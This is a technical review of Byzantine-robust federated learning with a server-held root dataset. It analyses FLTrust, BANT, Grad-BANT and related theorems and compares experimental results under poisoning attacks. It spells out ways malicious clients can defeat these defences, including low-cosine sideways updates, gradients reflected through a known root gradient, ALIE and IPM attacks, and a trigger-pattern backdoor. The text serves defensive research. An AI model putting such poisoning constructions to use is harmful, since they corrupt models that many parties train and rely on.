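The root-only baseline has an error of order σ√(d/n_0). According to Zhao and Wan, the guarantees for several earlier root-dataset methods, including Zeno and ByGARS, are of the same order.

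The table applies both formulas to a model with 10,000 parameters and clients with 100 examples each. Errors are in units of σ and omit constants and logarithms, so the pattern matters more than the exact values.

| Root examples | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.05 | Root only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
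| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

A hundred root examples capture much of the benefit. Increasing the number to 10,000 cuts the combined method's error by less than half, because the 1/√m term from the clients remains. The root-only error keeps falling and drops below the combined method's error at around αmd root examples, or 200,000 when α = 0.2. With that much clean data on the server, there is little reason to use the clients' updates.

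The table also assumes far more clients than most federated systems have. For 10,000 parameters and α = 0.2, d/α is 50,000. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that they have no useful bound when parameters greatly outnumber clients. With 100 clients, a million parameters and 100 root examples, their bound on the gradient error is about 1,100σ, eleven times the root-only error of 100σ.

In that case, no method could improve much on the root dataset alone. The 20 honest clients have a total of 2,000 examples. Even if the server could identify every honest client, it would have 2,100 clean examples, including its own, and an error of about 22σ. Honest clients can therefore reduce the root-only error by at most a factor of 4.6, unless the server has more information about the gradients.

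Zhao and Wan's guarantee also requires that the attacker not know the root data. Otherwise, half of the clients could send honest gradients reflected through the root gradient. The two groups of gradients would then lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the root gradient, and the server could not use the root data to tell them apart. Keeping the root data secret becomes harder as training goes on, because the server uses the same examples in every round and sends out models that depend on them.

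### What the best possible rate might be

Zhao and Wan call their estimator optimal because they also prove that no estimator can guarantee an error below σ/√(2α), or below σ/(√2 α) if the attacker chooses which points to replace. In the proof, the true mean lies along one of the d coordinate axes, and the attacker makes the untrusted data look the same whichever axis it is. An estimator can therefore identify the axis only from the root dataset, and a few examples are not enough to pick one out of d.

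The lower bound holds only for very small root datasets, with

$$n_0 \le \frac{\ln(d/4)}{2\alpha\,(\ln(2/\alpha)+1)}$$

For a million parameters and α = 0.2, the bound covers root datasets of at most nine examples. The model would need about 10^58 parameters for the bound to cover a root dataset of 100 examples. The bound therefore does not establish the best possible error for a root dataset of the size Cao and colleagues recommend.

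The results of Chen, Compton and colleagues show that better rates are possible for Gaussian data. With a list of about 1/α candidates, the error cannot fall below the order of √log(1/α) standard deviations, but a longer list can do better. To achieve an error of ε standard deviations, the list must have length

$$L = \exp\!\left(\Theta\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

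and a list of that length is enough, regardless of the number of parameters. Choosing from it takes on the order of (log L)/ε² verified points. For α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that is about 26,000, leaving out constants. Using verified data alone with a million parameters would take about 100 million.

Charikar and colleagues' converse gives a lower bound on this number. If k verified points are enough, then a list of about (1/α)^k candidates is also enough, so k must be at least on the order of log(1/α)/ε², or about 160 in the example. The true requirement is therefore between 160 and 26,000, again ignoring constants, and the gap widens as ε shrinks.

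The algorithm of Chen, Compton and colleagues is far from practical at this accuracy. The number of untrusted samples it needs grows as d to a power proportional to log L, which is about 260 here, plus a term exponential in L itself.

Chen, Compton and colleagues describe the optimal rates for semi-verified learning as an open question, citing Chaudhuri and colleagues, who pose a broader one. Chaudhuri and colleagues study high-dimensional Gaussian data with any mixture of corruption probabilities, and their upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of √d. They give semi-verified learning as an example where their upper bound is too high, because it grows with d although earlier work had already achieved errors that do not. They conclude that a full answer needs new measures of robustness.

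Two papers from 2026 address related problems but do not settle this one. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) gives the best rates achievable without verified data, but only when the corrupt share β is below one half. The squared error due to corruption is of order σ²β² log(e/(1 − 2β)), which is about 1.2σ² at β = 0.49. Knowing that the honest data are Gaussian therefore keeps the error small almost up to the one-half limit, but does not raise the limit. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) starts from a list-decoding step and reaches any desired accuracy, but assumes a weaker attacker.

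### What remains of the other two views

These results support the one-half limit, since a list made without verified data must contain at least two candidates when α = 1/2. They also show that the clients' updates remain useful beyond that limit. Even with 80% malicious clients, the updates can narrow the possible answers to a handful.

They also support the claims that a root dataset removes any fixed limit on the malicious share and that the dataset can be small, but not the stronger claim that the number of malicious clients stops mattering. In Zhao and Wan's bound, the factor 1/√α is 1.6 when 60 of 100 clients are malicious, 3.2 when 90 are, and 10 when 99 are, and there is no bound when all 100 are. The number of clients needed grows as 1/α.

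The parameter α is the share of clients whose data resemble the root dataset, which may be smaller than the share of honest clients. Suppose the 20 honest clients are ten children's hospitals and ten general hospitals whose updates form two separate groups. If the root dataset comes from a general hospital, α is 0.1 rather than 0.2, and the server may mistake the children's hospitals' updates for another group fabricated by the attacker.

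## Whether any convergence theorem covers a malicious majority

Several convergence theorems cover a malicious majority, though FLTrust's does not, and most of them guarantee no better result than a server could get by training on its root dataset alone. A convergence theorem guarantees that training brings the model close to the best one, or at least to a point where the gradient is nearly zero. Unlike an experiment, it covers every attack its assumptions allow.

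### FLTrust's theorem

Cao and colleagues state their Theorem 1 for "an arbitrary number of malicious clients" under three assumptions:

- The true loss F is strongly convex. Its curvature is at least μ in every direction and never more than L. Neural networks do not have such losses.
- The gradient computed from a single example rarely strays far from its average.
- The root dataset and every client's dataset are independent samples from the same distribution.

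The theorem also has each client take a single gradient step per round. Let $D_t$ be the distance between the model after t rounds and the best model w\*, and let γ be the step size. Then, with high probability,

$$D_t \le q^t D_0 + \frac{12\gamma\Delta_1}{1-q}, \qquad q = \sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\gamma\Delta_2 + 2\gamma L$$

Δ₁ and Δ₂ bound the sampling error of the root gradient. Both are roughly proportional to √(d/n₀), where d is the number of parameters and n₀ the number of root examples. If q is below 1, the first term decays to zero and the model ends up within 12γΔ₁/(1 − q) of the optimal one. Neither n nor f appears in the formula, so the theorem seems to cover any number of malicious clients.

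Molodtsov and colleagues object to the third assumption because federated clients rarely have identical data. However, the proof does not use the clients' data. It relies only on the fact that each update FLTrust keeps has a positive cosine with the server update and, after rescaling, the same length.

### A distance that never has to shrink

The square root in q comes from a lemma that sets the step size to μ/(2L²). With that step, the last term, 2γL, equals μ/L. Even if the root dataset is perfect and Δ₂ is zero,

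$$q = \sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + \frac{\mu}{L}$$

This is more than 1 for every μ up to L, the largest value μ can take, so no loss function meets the condition q < 1. It is 1.010 when μ/L is 0.01, 1.099 when μ/L is 0.1, and 1.866 when μ and L are equal. With q = 1.099, the first term alone allows the distance to grow about 12,000-fold in 100 rounds. The theorem states only that the distance is "bounded", which adds little because Cao and colleagues separately assume that all permitted models lie within a fixed distance of w\*.

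Changing the step size does not help. At distance D from w\*, the gradient has norm at most LD, so even a perfect step brings the model at most γLD closer. The term 2γL allows for an attack that pushes the model up to 2γLD farther away in the same round.

The proof allows a gap this large between the aggregate and the server's gradient because it adds their lengths, as if the two could point in opposite directions, which FLTrust rules out. Making full use of the positive cosines would reduce the factor of 2 to √2, but an argument of this kind needs a factor below 1.

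### What happens when every client is malicious

The claim is false when every client is malicious, so no proof could establish it for that case without a change to the rule. For example, the loss F(w) = ½‖w‖² has its best model at w = 0, and its gradient at w is w. Both μ and L are 1, so the step size in the proof is 0.5. If the root dataset is perfect, the server update is −w. A server that used only this update would halve its distance from the best model in every round.

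Now let all the clients send the same update, one with a cosine of 0.1 to −w. The low scores do not weaken the attack, because FLTrust divides by their sum. The aggregate is as long as the server update but points almost entirely sideways. The squared distance from the best model is multiplied by

$$1 - 2(0.5)(0.1) + 0.5^2 = 1.15$$

The distance itself therefore grows by about 7% a round and doubles in ten rounds.

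For a general step size γ and cosine c, the multiplier is 1 − 2γc + γ², which exceeds 1 whenever c is below γ/2. The attacker can therefore drive the model away at any fixed step size by choosing a small enough cosine. If the server shrinks its steps over time, the attacker can shrink its cosines too, and the model never gets closer.

### How numbers of clients add up to weight

When some clients are honest, the outcome depends on the total weight of each group. A malicious client with a cosine of 0.1 has a tenth of the weight of an honest client with a cosine of 1, so ninety malicious clients have a combined weight of 9, against 10 for ten honest clients. If the honest clients' cosines fall to 0.2, their combined weight falls to 2, while that of the malicious clients stays at 9.

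The table gives the factor by which the distance changes in one round, for the same loss, step size and perfect root dataset. All malicious clients send the same update, with a cosine of 0.1. The sideways parts of the honest updates cancel out, as independent noise roughly does with enough clients.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Honest cosine 1 | Honest cosine 0.5 | Honest cosine 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
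| 50 | 0.543 | 0.788 | 0.932 |
| 90 | 0.751 | 0.935 | 1.025 |
| 95 | 0.859 | 0.990 | 1.047 |

With 90 malicious clients, the model approaches the best one quickly if the honest clients' cosines are 1, but moves away from it if they are 0.2. The change from approaching to moving away happens at a cosine of about 0.29. With 99 malicious clients, the model's distance from the best one grows by 1.5% a round even if the one honest client has a cosine of 1.

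Honest cosines tend to fall during training because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the noise from each client's limited data does not. An honest update has a cosine of 0.2 with a perfect root gradient when its noise is about five times as long as the true gradient. As honest cosines fall, training moves from the left of the table towards the right, and with 90 malicious clients it stalls once they fall to about 0.29.

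A lower cosine also means less weight, so a cosine of 0.1 is not always the attacker's best choice. If ten honest clients have a cosine of 1, the 90 malicious clients do the most damage with cosines near 0.3, which raises the factor from 0.75 to 0.83.

Requiring a minimum cosine would give FLTrust a real guarantee, at least with a perfect root dataset. If the loss has curvature of at most L, an update as long as the gradient, with a cosine of c to the downhill direction, lowers the loss whenever c > γL/2. A server that rejected all updates below this threshold could lower its loss with every step it took, however many clients were malicious. In the example the threshold is 0.25, so the server would reject every malicious update in the table. It would also reject honest updates with a cosine of 0.2, unless it took smaller steps.

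### A model chosen with the data that judge it

The proofs for BANT and its relatives track the root loss instead of the distance to the best model. Such a proof must account for the server using the same root data to choose the model and to measure its quality.

Chen and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in a setting without a root dataset. Malicious clients who know the honest clients' data can make each new model depend on those data in unpredictable ways, so the data no longer act as a fresh sample. Chen and colleagues therefore proved that the aggregated gradient is accurate for all models at once, including any an attacker might produce. Cao and colleagues adapted this argument to the root gradient, and that part of their proof does not cause the problem with q.

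Zeno's server draws a fresh sample in each round and uses it to decide which updates to keep. The expected loss on that sample equals the true loss for any model fixed in advance, but not for a model the server chose because it did well on the sample. According to Molodtsov and colleagues, Zeno's convergence proof does not account for the chosen model's dependence on the sample.

Suppose ten candidate models all have a true loss of 1.0, and a small sample measures each as 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The lowest measured loss will almost always be 0.9, although that candidate's true loss is still 1.0. Selecting the candidate with the lowest measured loss in every round makes progress look faster than it is.

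The objection is to the proof and does not show that Zeno fails in practice. An extra error term can account for the difference, and Molodtsov and colleagues include one in their own theorem.

### The BANT theorem

The theorem for BANT assumes a convex root loss with curvature of at most L, a step size of at most 1/(13L) and at least one honest client in every round. Malicious clients may know everything the other clients compute. If F is the loss that training is meant to minimise, then

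$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(w^t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{4n}{\beta(n-f)}\cdot\frac{\Delta_0}{\gamma T} + 6L\gamma\sigma^2 + 3\delta_1 + 4\zeta$$

The left side is the average squared gradient over T rounds, which would be zero if the model were already optimal. The theorem covers a malicious majority because the right side is finite for any f up to n − 1.

The starting term contains Δ₀, which is how far the root loss can fall from its initial value, and β, the parameter in BANT's weight formula. The term shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but its factor n/(n − f) makes it ten times as large when 90 of 100 clients are malicious as when none are.

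The factor follows from the way BANT assigns weights. Let $a_i$ be the amount by which client i's update would reduce the root loss, or zero if it would not reduce it. The client's weight is at least β times its share of all these reductions, and convexity ensures that the root loss falls by at least the weighted sum:

$$\beta\,\frac{\sum_i a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i} \;\ge\; \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i a_i \;\ge\; \beta\,\frac{n-f}{n}\,\bar a$$

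Here $\bar a$ is the average of $a_i$ over the honest clients. With ten honest clients who each offer a reduction of 1, and β = 1, the bound guarantees a fall of only 0.1 per round. In the actual worst case the fall is 0.48, which happens when the 90 malicious clients each offer a reduction of 0.24. They can't slow the server more by offering less, because they would get too little weight, or by offering more, because their updates would help the server too much. The published factor therefore overstates the slowdown that malicious clients can cause.

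The noise term depends on σ², the variance of the honest clients' gradients. The server can make this term as small as it likes by taking smaller steps, but training then takes more rounds.

The heterogeneity condition requires each honest client's squared gradient error to stay below δ₁ + δ₂‖∇F‖², with δ₂ at most 1/12. The term 3δ₁ does not shrink with more rounds, smaller steps or more honest clients. Molodtsov and colleagues consider a term of this kind unavoidable when some clients are Byzantine.

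The root error term ζ comes from the limited size of the root dataset and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n₀. When clients have different data, the theorem treats the server as one of the honest devices and assumes that the root examples come from the server's distribution.

AutoBANT, in which the server searches for the best weights in each round, has a stronger guarantee. Its theorem does not require convexity, its bound has no n/(n − f) factor, and the noise term is divided by the number of honest clients. If the server finds nearly perfect weights, the error that remains after many rounds with small steps is 3δ₁ + 2ζ. An error of ε in the search adds 4ε/γ to this, where γ is the step size, so smaller steps require a more accurate search.

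### The Grad-BANT theorem

*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* later extended the guarantee to Grad-BANT. The theorem includes an explicit measure of how well the root data represent the honest clients:

$$\|\nabla F_0(w) - \nabla F(w)\|^2 \le \eta_0 + \eta_1\|\nabla F(w)\|^2, \qquad \eta_1 < 1$$

F₀ is the root loss and F is the average loss of the honest clients. If clients send full gradients without compression, and the step size is at most (1 − η₁)/(2L(1 + δ₂)), the result is

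$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla F(w^t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{4n}{\beta(n-f)}\cdot\frac{\Delta_0}{(1-\eta_1)\gamma T} + \frac{2\eta_0}{1-\eta_1} + \frac{2L\gamma\delta_1}{1-\eta_1}$$

The first term has the same n/(n − f) factor as in BANT. The second is the root error, which remains however long training lasts. The third is the heterogeneity term, which the server can reduce here by taking smaller steps.

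Heterogeneity still matters. If the root examples come from one hospital whose patients differ from the rest, the difference appears in η₀. Under the theorem, small steps can overcome disagreement among clients but not a difference between the root data and the average client.

Grad-BANT also avoids BANT's need for convexity. The length penalty in its score is at least as large as the most that curvature could add to the loss. Because the squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths, averaging several updates with positive scores cannot raise the root loss. The penalty also sets a minimum cosine, which FLTrust lacks. An update as long as the root gradient gets a positive score only if its cosine with that gradient exceeds γL/2.

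Compression reduces the permitted step size and slightly increases the root-error term, because the server has only approximate cosines. The dependence on f stays the same.

### The same guarantees without clients

A server that minimises the root loss by itself ends at a point where the root gradient is zero. Under the Grad-BANT assumption, the squared gradient of F there is at most η₀ + η₁‖∇F‖², which rearranges to

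$$\|\nabla F\|^2 \le \frac{\eta_0}{1-\eta_1}$$

This is half the floor in the Grad-BANT theorem. The same comparison is possible for the other methods.

| Method | What the theorem limits | Floor with clients | Floor with the root dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Distance to the best model | None proved | 16Δ₁/μ |
| BANT | Squared gradient | 3δ₁ + 4ζ | 2.4δ₁ + 2.4ζ |
| AutoBANT | Squared gradient | 3δ₁ + 2ζ | 2.4δ₁ + 2.4ζ |
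| Grad-BANT | Squared gradient | 2η₀/(1 − η₁) | η₀/(1 − η₁) |

For FLTrust, the root-only figure follows from Cao and colleagues' lemmas. Without clients, the problematic 2γL term disappears, the factor 24 in q falls to 8, and the 12 in the error term falls to 4. The distance then shrinks if Δ₂ is below μ/32, and the floor is about 16Δ₁/μ when Δ₂ is negligible. The condition on Δ₂ means that n₀ must grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the lemmas give no useful guarantee for a neural network with a million parameters and 100 root examples, even without clients.

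For BANT and AutoBANT, the calculation uses ζ as the upper bound on the squared sampling error of the root gradient and sets δ₂ to its maximum of 1/12. AutoBANT's floor is slightly better than the root-only floor in ζ and slightly worse in δ₁. Differences this small reflect the details of the proofs more than the methods.

Kritharakis and colleagues' inequality for keeping the single best client model fits the same pattern. If the root loss is within δ of the true loss for every model, the model that minimizes the root loss has a true loss within 2δ of the best possible. Choosing among client models this way can add an error of 2δ in every round. If an honest client's training closes a tenth of the remaining gap each round, these errors build up to a floor of 20δ. Kritharakis and colleagues write that they can prove full convergence bounds, but they leave out the theorems and proofs.

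Regatti and colleagues' proof for ByGARS++ covers only malicious clients that rescale honest gradients. It also assumes that the server's gradient equals the true gradient on average in every round. This holds if the server keeps drawing fresh clean examples, but not if it reuses a fixed set of 100. With an endless supply of fresh examples, the server would also reach the best model without any clients, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

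### Why one attacker can cancel the gain

Better proofs would not remove this pattern, because BANT accepts every update that lowers the root loss. Suppose one malicious client knows the root data and always sends the root gradient. With a suitable step size, that update lowers the root loss unless the loss is already at its minimum. The inequality for BANT's weights then implies that the root loss falls in each round by at least β/n times the reduction this client's update would achieve alone. The loss therefore keeps falling until the model reaches the minimum of the root loss, which is the root-only baseline.

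Even if the other 99 clients are all honest, BANT discards their updates once they start to raise the root loss, although those updates would improve the model. The attack also works against AutoBANT and Grad-BANT, but with a non-convex loss the model may end at another point where the root gradient is zero. Against an attacker who knows the root data, none of these methods can guarantee more than the root dataset provides.

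Without this attack, the clients can help a great deal. Suppose the true loss is half the squared distance from w\*, and the root loss is half the squared distance from a slightly wrong point ŵ. Honest updates point towards w\*. If the steps are small, BANT accepts them as long as they also bring the model closer to ŵ. A model that approaches w\* at right angles to the line between w\* and ŵ keeps getting closer to ŵ until it reaches w\*, so BANT can accept every step. In a model with many parameters, the sampling error in the root data is usually almost perpendicular to the direction of training, so the honest clients can correct most of it. A method may therefore beat the root-only baseline in experiments even though its worst-case guarantee is no better than the baseline's.

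### The theorem that does show a gain

Zhao and Wan's theorem in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* is the exception, covering a malicious majority and proving a gain over the root-only baseline. It requires the honest clients' data and the root data to come from the same distribution, in addition to the strongly convex loss and large number of clients described earlier.

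It needs surprisingly few root examples. The theorem requires

$$n_0 \ge 2\ln\frac{nT}{p}$$

where p sets the permitted probability of failure. With 500 clients, 1,000 rounds and p = 0.05, that is 33 examples. The number of parameters does not appear in this condition, whereas it determines how many root examples Cao and colleagues' lemmas need. The difference arises because Zhao and Wan use the root data for only a few directions and leave the rest to the clients.

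The theorem requires the root data to stay secret, which also blocks the attack that reduces BANT to its root-only baseline. The proofs for BANT and Grad-BANT do not use secrecy, so they do not show whether hiding the root dataset would give those methods a better guarantee.

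## What experiments with a malicious majority have found

In simulations, servers with a root dataset have trained good models when 60% of clients were malicious, and in some cases when 90% were. Most of these models were far better than one trained on the root dataset alone. But some of the same methods failed under a different attack with only 40% malicious clients, so the malicious share a method can tolerate depends on the attack.

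The simulations are small. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses 30 clients, up to 27 of them malicious, and trains for 30 rounds.

| Source | Clients | Clean examples at the server | Largest malicious share | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 100 in most tests | 100 | 95% | Digits, clothing, photos, tissue images, phone sensors |
| *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* | 10 | 100 to 2,000 | 70% | Photos |
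| *Federated Art Chase* | 10 | 1,000 | 100% | Sketches |
| Mai and colleagues | 450 or 1,000, of which 20 per round | 900 | 70% | Letters and digits, photos |
| Jiang and colleagues | 30 | 5 to 7 | 90% | Digits, clothing, traffic signs |
| Kritharakis and colleagues | 10 | 4,000 to 5,000 | 50% | Digits, clothing, photos |

The photos in all four cases come from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

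### FLTrust at 40%, 60% and 90%

Cao and colleagues ran most of their tests with 20% malicious clients. At that level, FLTrust's error rate on each of the six datasets was at most 0.04 higher than FedAvg's error rate without an attack.

They then raised the malicious share to 95% on one dataset, handwritten digits split unevenly among the clients. Their claim that FLTrust tolerates up to 90% malicious clients comes from this test, which included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against FLTrust itself. But when they compare all six datasets under the adaptive attack, they give a much lower figure for the same digits:

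| Dataset | Malicious share tolerated under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Digits, split evenly | Over 60% |
| Digits, split unevenly | Over 40% |
| Clothing | Up to 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 60% |
| Tissue images | Over 40% |
| Phone sensors | Up to 40% |

The two statements are strictly compatible, since 90% is over 40%, but "over 40%" would be a strange way to describe a method that works at 90%. The difference may come partly from the criterion. Cao and colleagues count an attack as tolerated if the error rate stays "similar" to FedAvg's without an attack, and they set no threshold. By that standard, FLTrust clearly tolerated a malicious majority under the adaptive attack on three of the six datasets. Their abstract claims 40% to 60%, which is the safer figure.

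The older rules did worse. On the unevenly split digits, the median and the trimmed mean had error rates above 0.85 once 40% of clients were malicious, even though their theoretical limit is one half.

In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows everything, including the server's own update. In each round, the attacker searches for malicious updates that push the global update as far as possible from the direction it would otherwise take. The search is by trial and error and tries 100 random changes of direction for each malicious client, although the digit model has more than 100,000 parameters. It also considers only the damage in the current round. A better search could well find stronger attacks, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may exist.

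Cao and colleagues' tests of modified versions of FLTrust, which used only 20% malicious clients, show how easily an experiment can miss a weakness. The version that does not rescale the updates kept its error rate at 0.08 or below under four attacks, including the adaptive one, but reached 0.94 under a fifth, which greatly enlarges the malicious updates. The version that includes the server's own update in the average stayed at 0.10 or below under four attacks and failed only under the adaptive one. Either version would have looked robust if Cao and colleagues had left out the one attack it failed under. The version that keeps negative trust scores failed under all five.

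### Comparisons with the root dataset alone

Attackers cannot affect the baseline model, which is trained only on the root dataset, so one measurement of it holds for every fraction of malicious clients. If a method does worse than this baseline, the server should ignore its clients and train on the root dataset alone.

On the digit dataset split unevenly among clients, Cao and colleagues report an error rate of 0.21 for training on the root dataset alone. Without an attack, the error rate was 0.05 for FLTrust and 0.04 for FedAvg. Wherever FLTrust's error under attack stayed close to 0.04, training with the clients was still much more accurate than using the root dataset alone. They give no root-only figures for the other five datasets.

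Two later papers measured the baseline and also tested a malicious majority. The table gives accuracies with 60% malicious clients.

| Source and data | Root examples | Root dataset alone | With clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, CIFAR-10 | 1,500 | 60.9% | 84.0% |
| The same | 100 | 28.7% | 84.4% |
| Mai and colleagues, letters and digits | 900 | About 22% | 79.9% |
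| The same, CIFAR-10 | 900 | About 22% | 53.6% |

The first two rows are for Grad-BANT under label flipping. The paper's text gives higher results, 91.3% with 1,500 root images and 89.4% with 100, but the table it cites shows 84.0% and 84.4%. The lower figures are more plausible because they come from 100 rounds of training under attack, and Grad-BANT reached only 91.0% in 200 rounds with no attack. The gain over 1,500 root images is therefore about 23 percentage points instead of 30, which is still large.

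Grad-BANT also outperformed that baseline when the clients had uneven data. In the most uneven split, its accuracy was 84.2% without an attack, 74.2% with 60% of clients flipping labels, and 75.3% with 60% reversing their updates.

In Mai and colleagues' experiments, half of the malicious clients reversed their updates and the other half trained on shifted labels. The table shows the best results from several settings, and accuracy depended heavily on the setting. In the test that reached 79.9%, the server also trained the model on its own data in every round. Accuracy was 75% when that training had a weight of 0.1, but fell to 21%, slightly below the root-only baseline, when the weight was 0.05.

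This method also depends on chance, because the server draws only 20 clients per round and needs at least six of the ten it keeps to be honest. If 60% of a large population is malicious, about one round in eight has fewer than six honest clients, so even a perfect filter would fail. At 70%, this happens in about four rounds out of ten. The server limits the damage in such rounds by capping the length of the combined update and training on its own data afterwards.

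When the server's own model is already strong, clients can add little to it and an attack can do more damage. In *Federated Art Chase*, the provider trained its model on 40,000 sketches before any client took part. The model's accuracy was 97.66% at that point and 97.64% after 50 rounds with ten honest clients. On the clients' own training data, which the provider had not seen, accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.5%.

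### Attacks that resemble honest updates

*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* has the most informative comparison of attacks. The table gives the best test accuracy each method reached on CIFAR-10 in 200 rounds with ten clients.

| Attack | Malicious share | Grad-BANT | FLTrust | Zeno | Centred clipping with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.0% | 76.7% | 91.9% | 84.0% |
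| Label flipping | 60% | 86.2% | 70.4% | 36.1% | 89.7% |
| Reversed updates | 60% | 87.8% | 59.4% | 85.9% | 89.1% |
| Random vectors | 40% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 13.4% |
| ALIE | 60% | 53.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 14.3% |
| IPM | 70% | 82.7% | 10.1% | 12.4% | 10.0% |

In ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), the malicious clients send the average honest update with a small shift in each parameter, no larger than the normal differences between honest clients. In inner product manipulation (IPM), they send a scaled-down, reversed copy of the honest average, so that the combined update points in the opposite direction to the honest average.

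In these results, the share of malicious clients that Grad-BANT can tolerate depends on the attack. It does well against IPM with 70% malicious clients and much worse against random vectors with 40%. If the main tests used 1,500 root images, as the paper's tests of unusual root datasets did, training on the root data alone gives 60.9% accuracy. Grad-BANT is then barely ahead of this baseline when 40% of clients send random vectors. It is behind the baseline under ALIE, and also when 60% of clients send random vectors, where its accuracy was 53.4%.

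FLTrust and Zeno did no better than guessing in the last three rows, while training on just 100 root images gives 28.7% accuracy. The FLTrust result for random vectors is surprising, because these should get trust scores close to zero. FLTrust was also about 15 points behind FedAvg with no attack, while Cao and colleagues found a difference of only two points on the same dataset. The implementation or its settings may therefore explain part of the failure.

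Three other baselines in the same comparison, TS-finetuned, TS-minimum-grad and TS-momentum, did much better against random vectors and ALIE, with accuracies between 85.7% and 90.3%. Against IPM they reached only 63.0% to 70.0%, well below Grad-BANT, and no method was best against every attack.

Anything that distorts the comparison with the root data can also weaken the defence. To save bandwidth, clients can compress their updates by sending a random tenth of the parameters, but this distorts the inner products on which Grad-BANT's scores depend. Under 60% label flipping, Grad-BANT's accuracy was 54.6% with this compression and 83.0% to 83.8% with three kinds that preserve inner products.

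Even without such distortion, similarity scores only loosely constrain an attacker's update. In *Federated Art Chase*, honest clients' updates had an average cosine of only about 0.4 with the server's update. At a cosine of 0.4, the part of an update perpendicular to the server's direction is 92% as long as the whole update. In an honest update, that part reflects the client's own data, but an attacker can choose any perpendicular direction and still get the same score.

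Two models can be equally similar to a reference and still have very different parameters. Faker, an attack that Wang, Hu and Zou proposed in 2023 in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, exploits this by looking for poisoned models that keep a high similarity score while differing as much as possible from an honest model. It applies to measures of distance and length as well as to cosine similarity.

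The earlier example with a quadratic loss and a perfect root dataset gives an idea of how many attackers this takes. Suppose the honest clients have cosines of 0.4 and the malicious ones all send the same update with a cosine of 0.1. With 90 malicious clients out of 100, FLTrust still brings the model about 3% closer to the best one each round, but with 95 the model moves about 1% further away.

### Backdoors at half and at all clients

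*Federated Art Chase* also tested a backdoor. Ten clients adjusted only the last layer of the provider's model. The malicious ones added a small white pattern to 20% of their training sketches and labeled those sketches as doughnuts. The attack succeeds on a non-doughnut sketch if adding the pattern makes the model classify it as a doughnut.

| Malicious clients | Attack success with FedAvg | Attack success with FLTrust |
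|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% |

With five malicious clients, FedAvg's ordinary accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point, so a provider monitoring accuracy alone would probably not have noticed the backdoor.

FLTrust weakened the backdoor by giving malicious clients lower trust scores, but it excluded no one, because every client's score was positive in every round. With five malicious clients, their combined weight fell from 50.1% under FedAvg to 26.6% under FLTrust. Rescaling the clients' updates also weakened the backdoor. The backdoor was still growing when training ended, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50, so longer training would probably have made it stronger.

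When all ten clients are malicious, they receive all the weight, however low their scores. Their updates also remain similar to the server's update in most respects, because they are computed from data that are 80% clean.

The experiment did not test six to nine malicious clients. If the average trust scores stayed as they were with five, seven malicious clients would have 46% of the weight, eight would have 60% and nine would have 77%. FLTrust's protection would then decline gradually as the number of malicious clients grew. This is only a projection, because the scores change as the backdoor enters the model.

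The number of malicious clients can also be a poor measure of an attack's strength. In a second attack, malicious clients relabelled their circles as doughnuts. Under FedAvg, three malicious clients made the model misclassify 12.6% of circles, and FLTrust reduced this to 0.8%. Five malicious clients had no effect under either rule. The three happened to hold 64% of the training circles, while the five held only 21%.

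Cao and colleagues report better results against a backdoor, whose success rate stayed near zero with up to 95% malicious clients. Their attackers multiplied each malicious update by the number of clients, and FLTrust's rescaling cancels this multiplication. The clients in *Federated Art Chase* did not enlarge their updates, which makes the attack harder to block by rescaling. They also did not try to evade FLTrust.

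The clients offered this provider too little benefit to justify the risk. They could improve results on their own data by about one percentage point, but with five of them malicious, the provider would also have ended up with a backdoor that worked 4% of the time, even with FLTrust.

### When rules without trusted data also succeed

In the comparison of attacks on CIFAR-10, centred clipping with bucketing had the best result against 60% label flipping, at 89.7%. It uses no root dataset. The server averages the updates in small random groups and then limits how far each group's average can move the model from a running reference. The method outperformed Grad-BANT against this attack and also when 60% of clients reversed their updates.

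These results show that label flipping and reversed updates are weak tests of a root dataset, since a method with no trusted information can withstand both even with a malicious majority. The same rule fell to 14.3% under ALIE. The results do not contradict the one-half limit, because that limit concerns guarantees.

Kritharakis and colleagues tested loss-based clustering with exactly five malicious clients out of ten, so the attackers never had a majority. On CIFAR-10, both their method and Multi-Krum, which uses no trusted data, had accuracies of about 65% under label flipping, reversed updates and added noise. However, they gave Multi-Krum the correct number of attackers, which loss-based clustering does not need.

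Trusted data made a clear difference in only one of the three attacks. Under label flipping, loss-based clustering reached 98.4% on digits and 88.7% on clothing, while Multi-Krum reached 49.8% and 43.1%. The flipped labels made the malicious updates resemble one another, so Multi-Krum selected them as the honest group.

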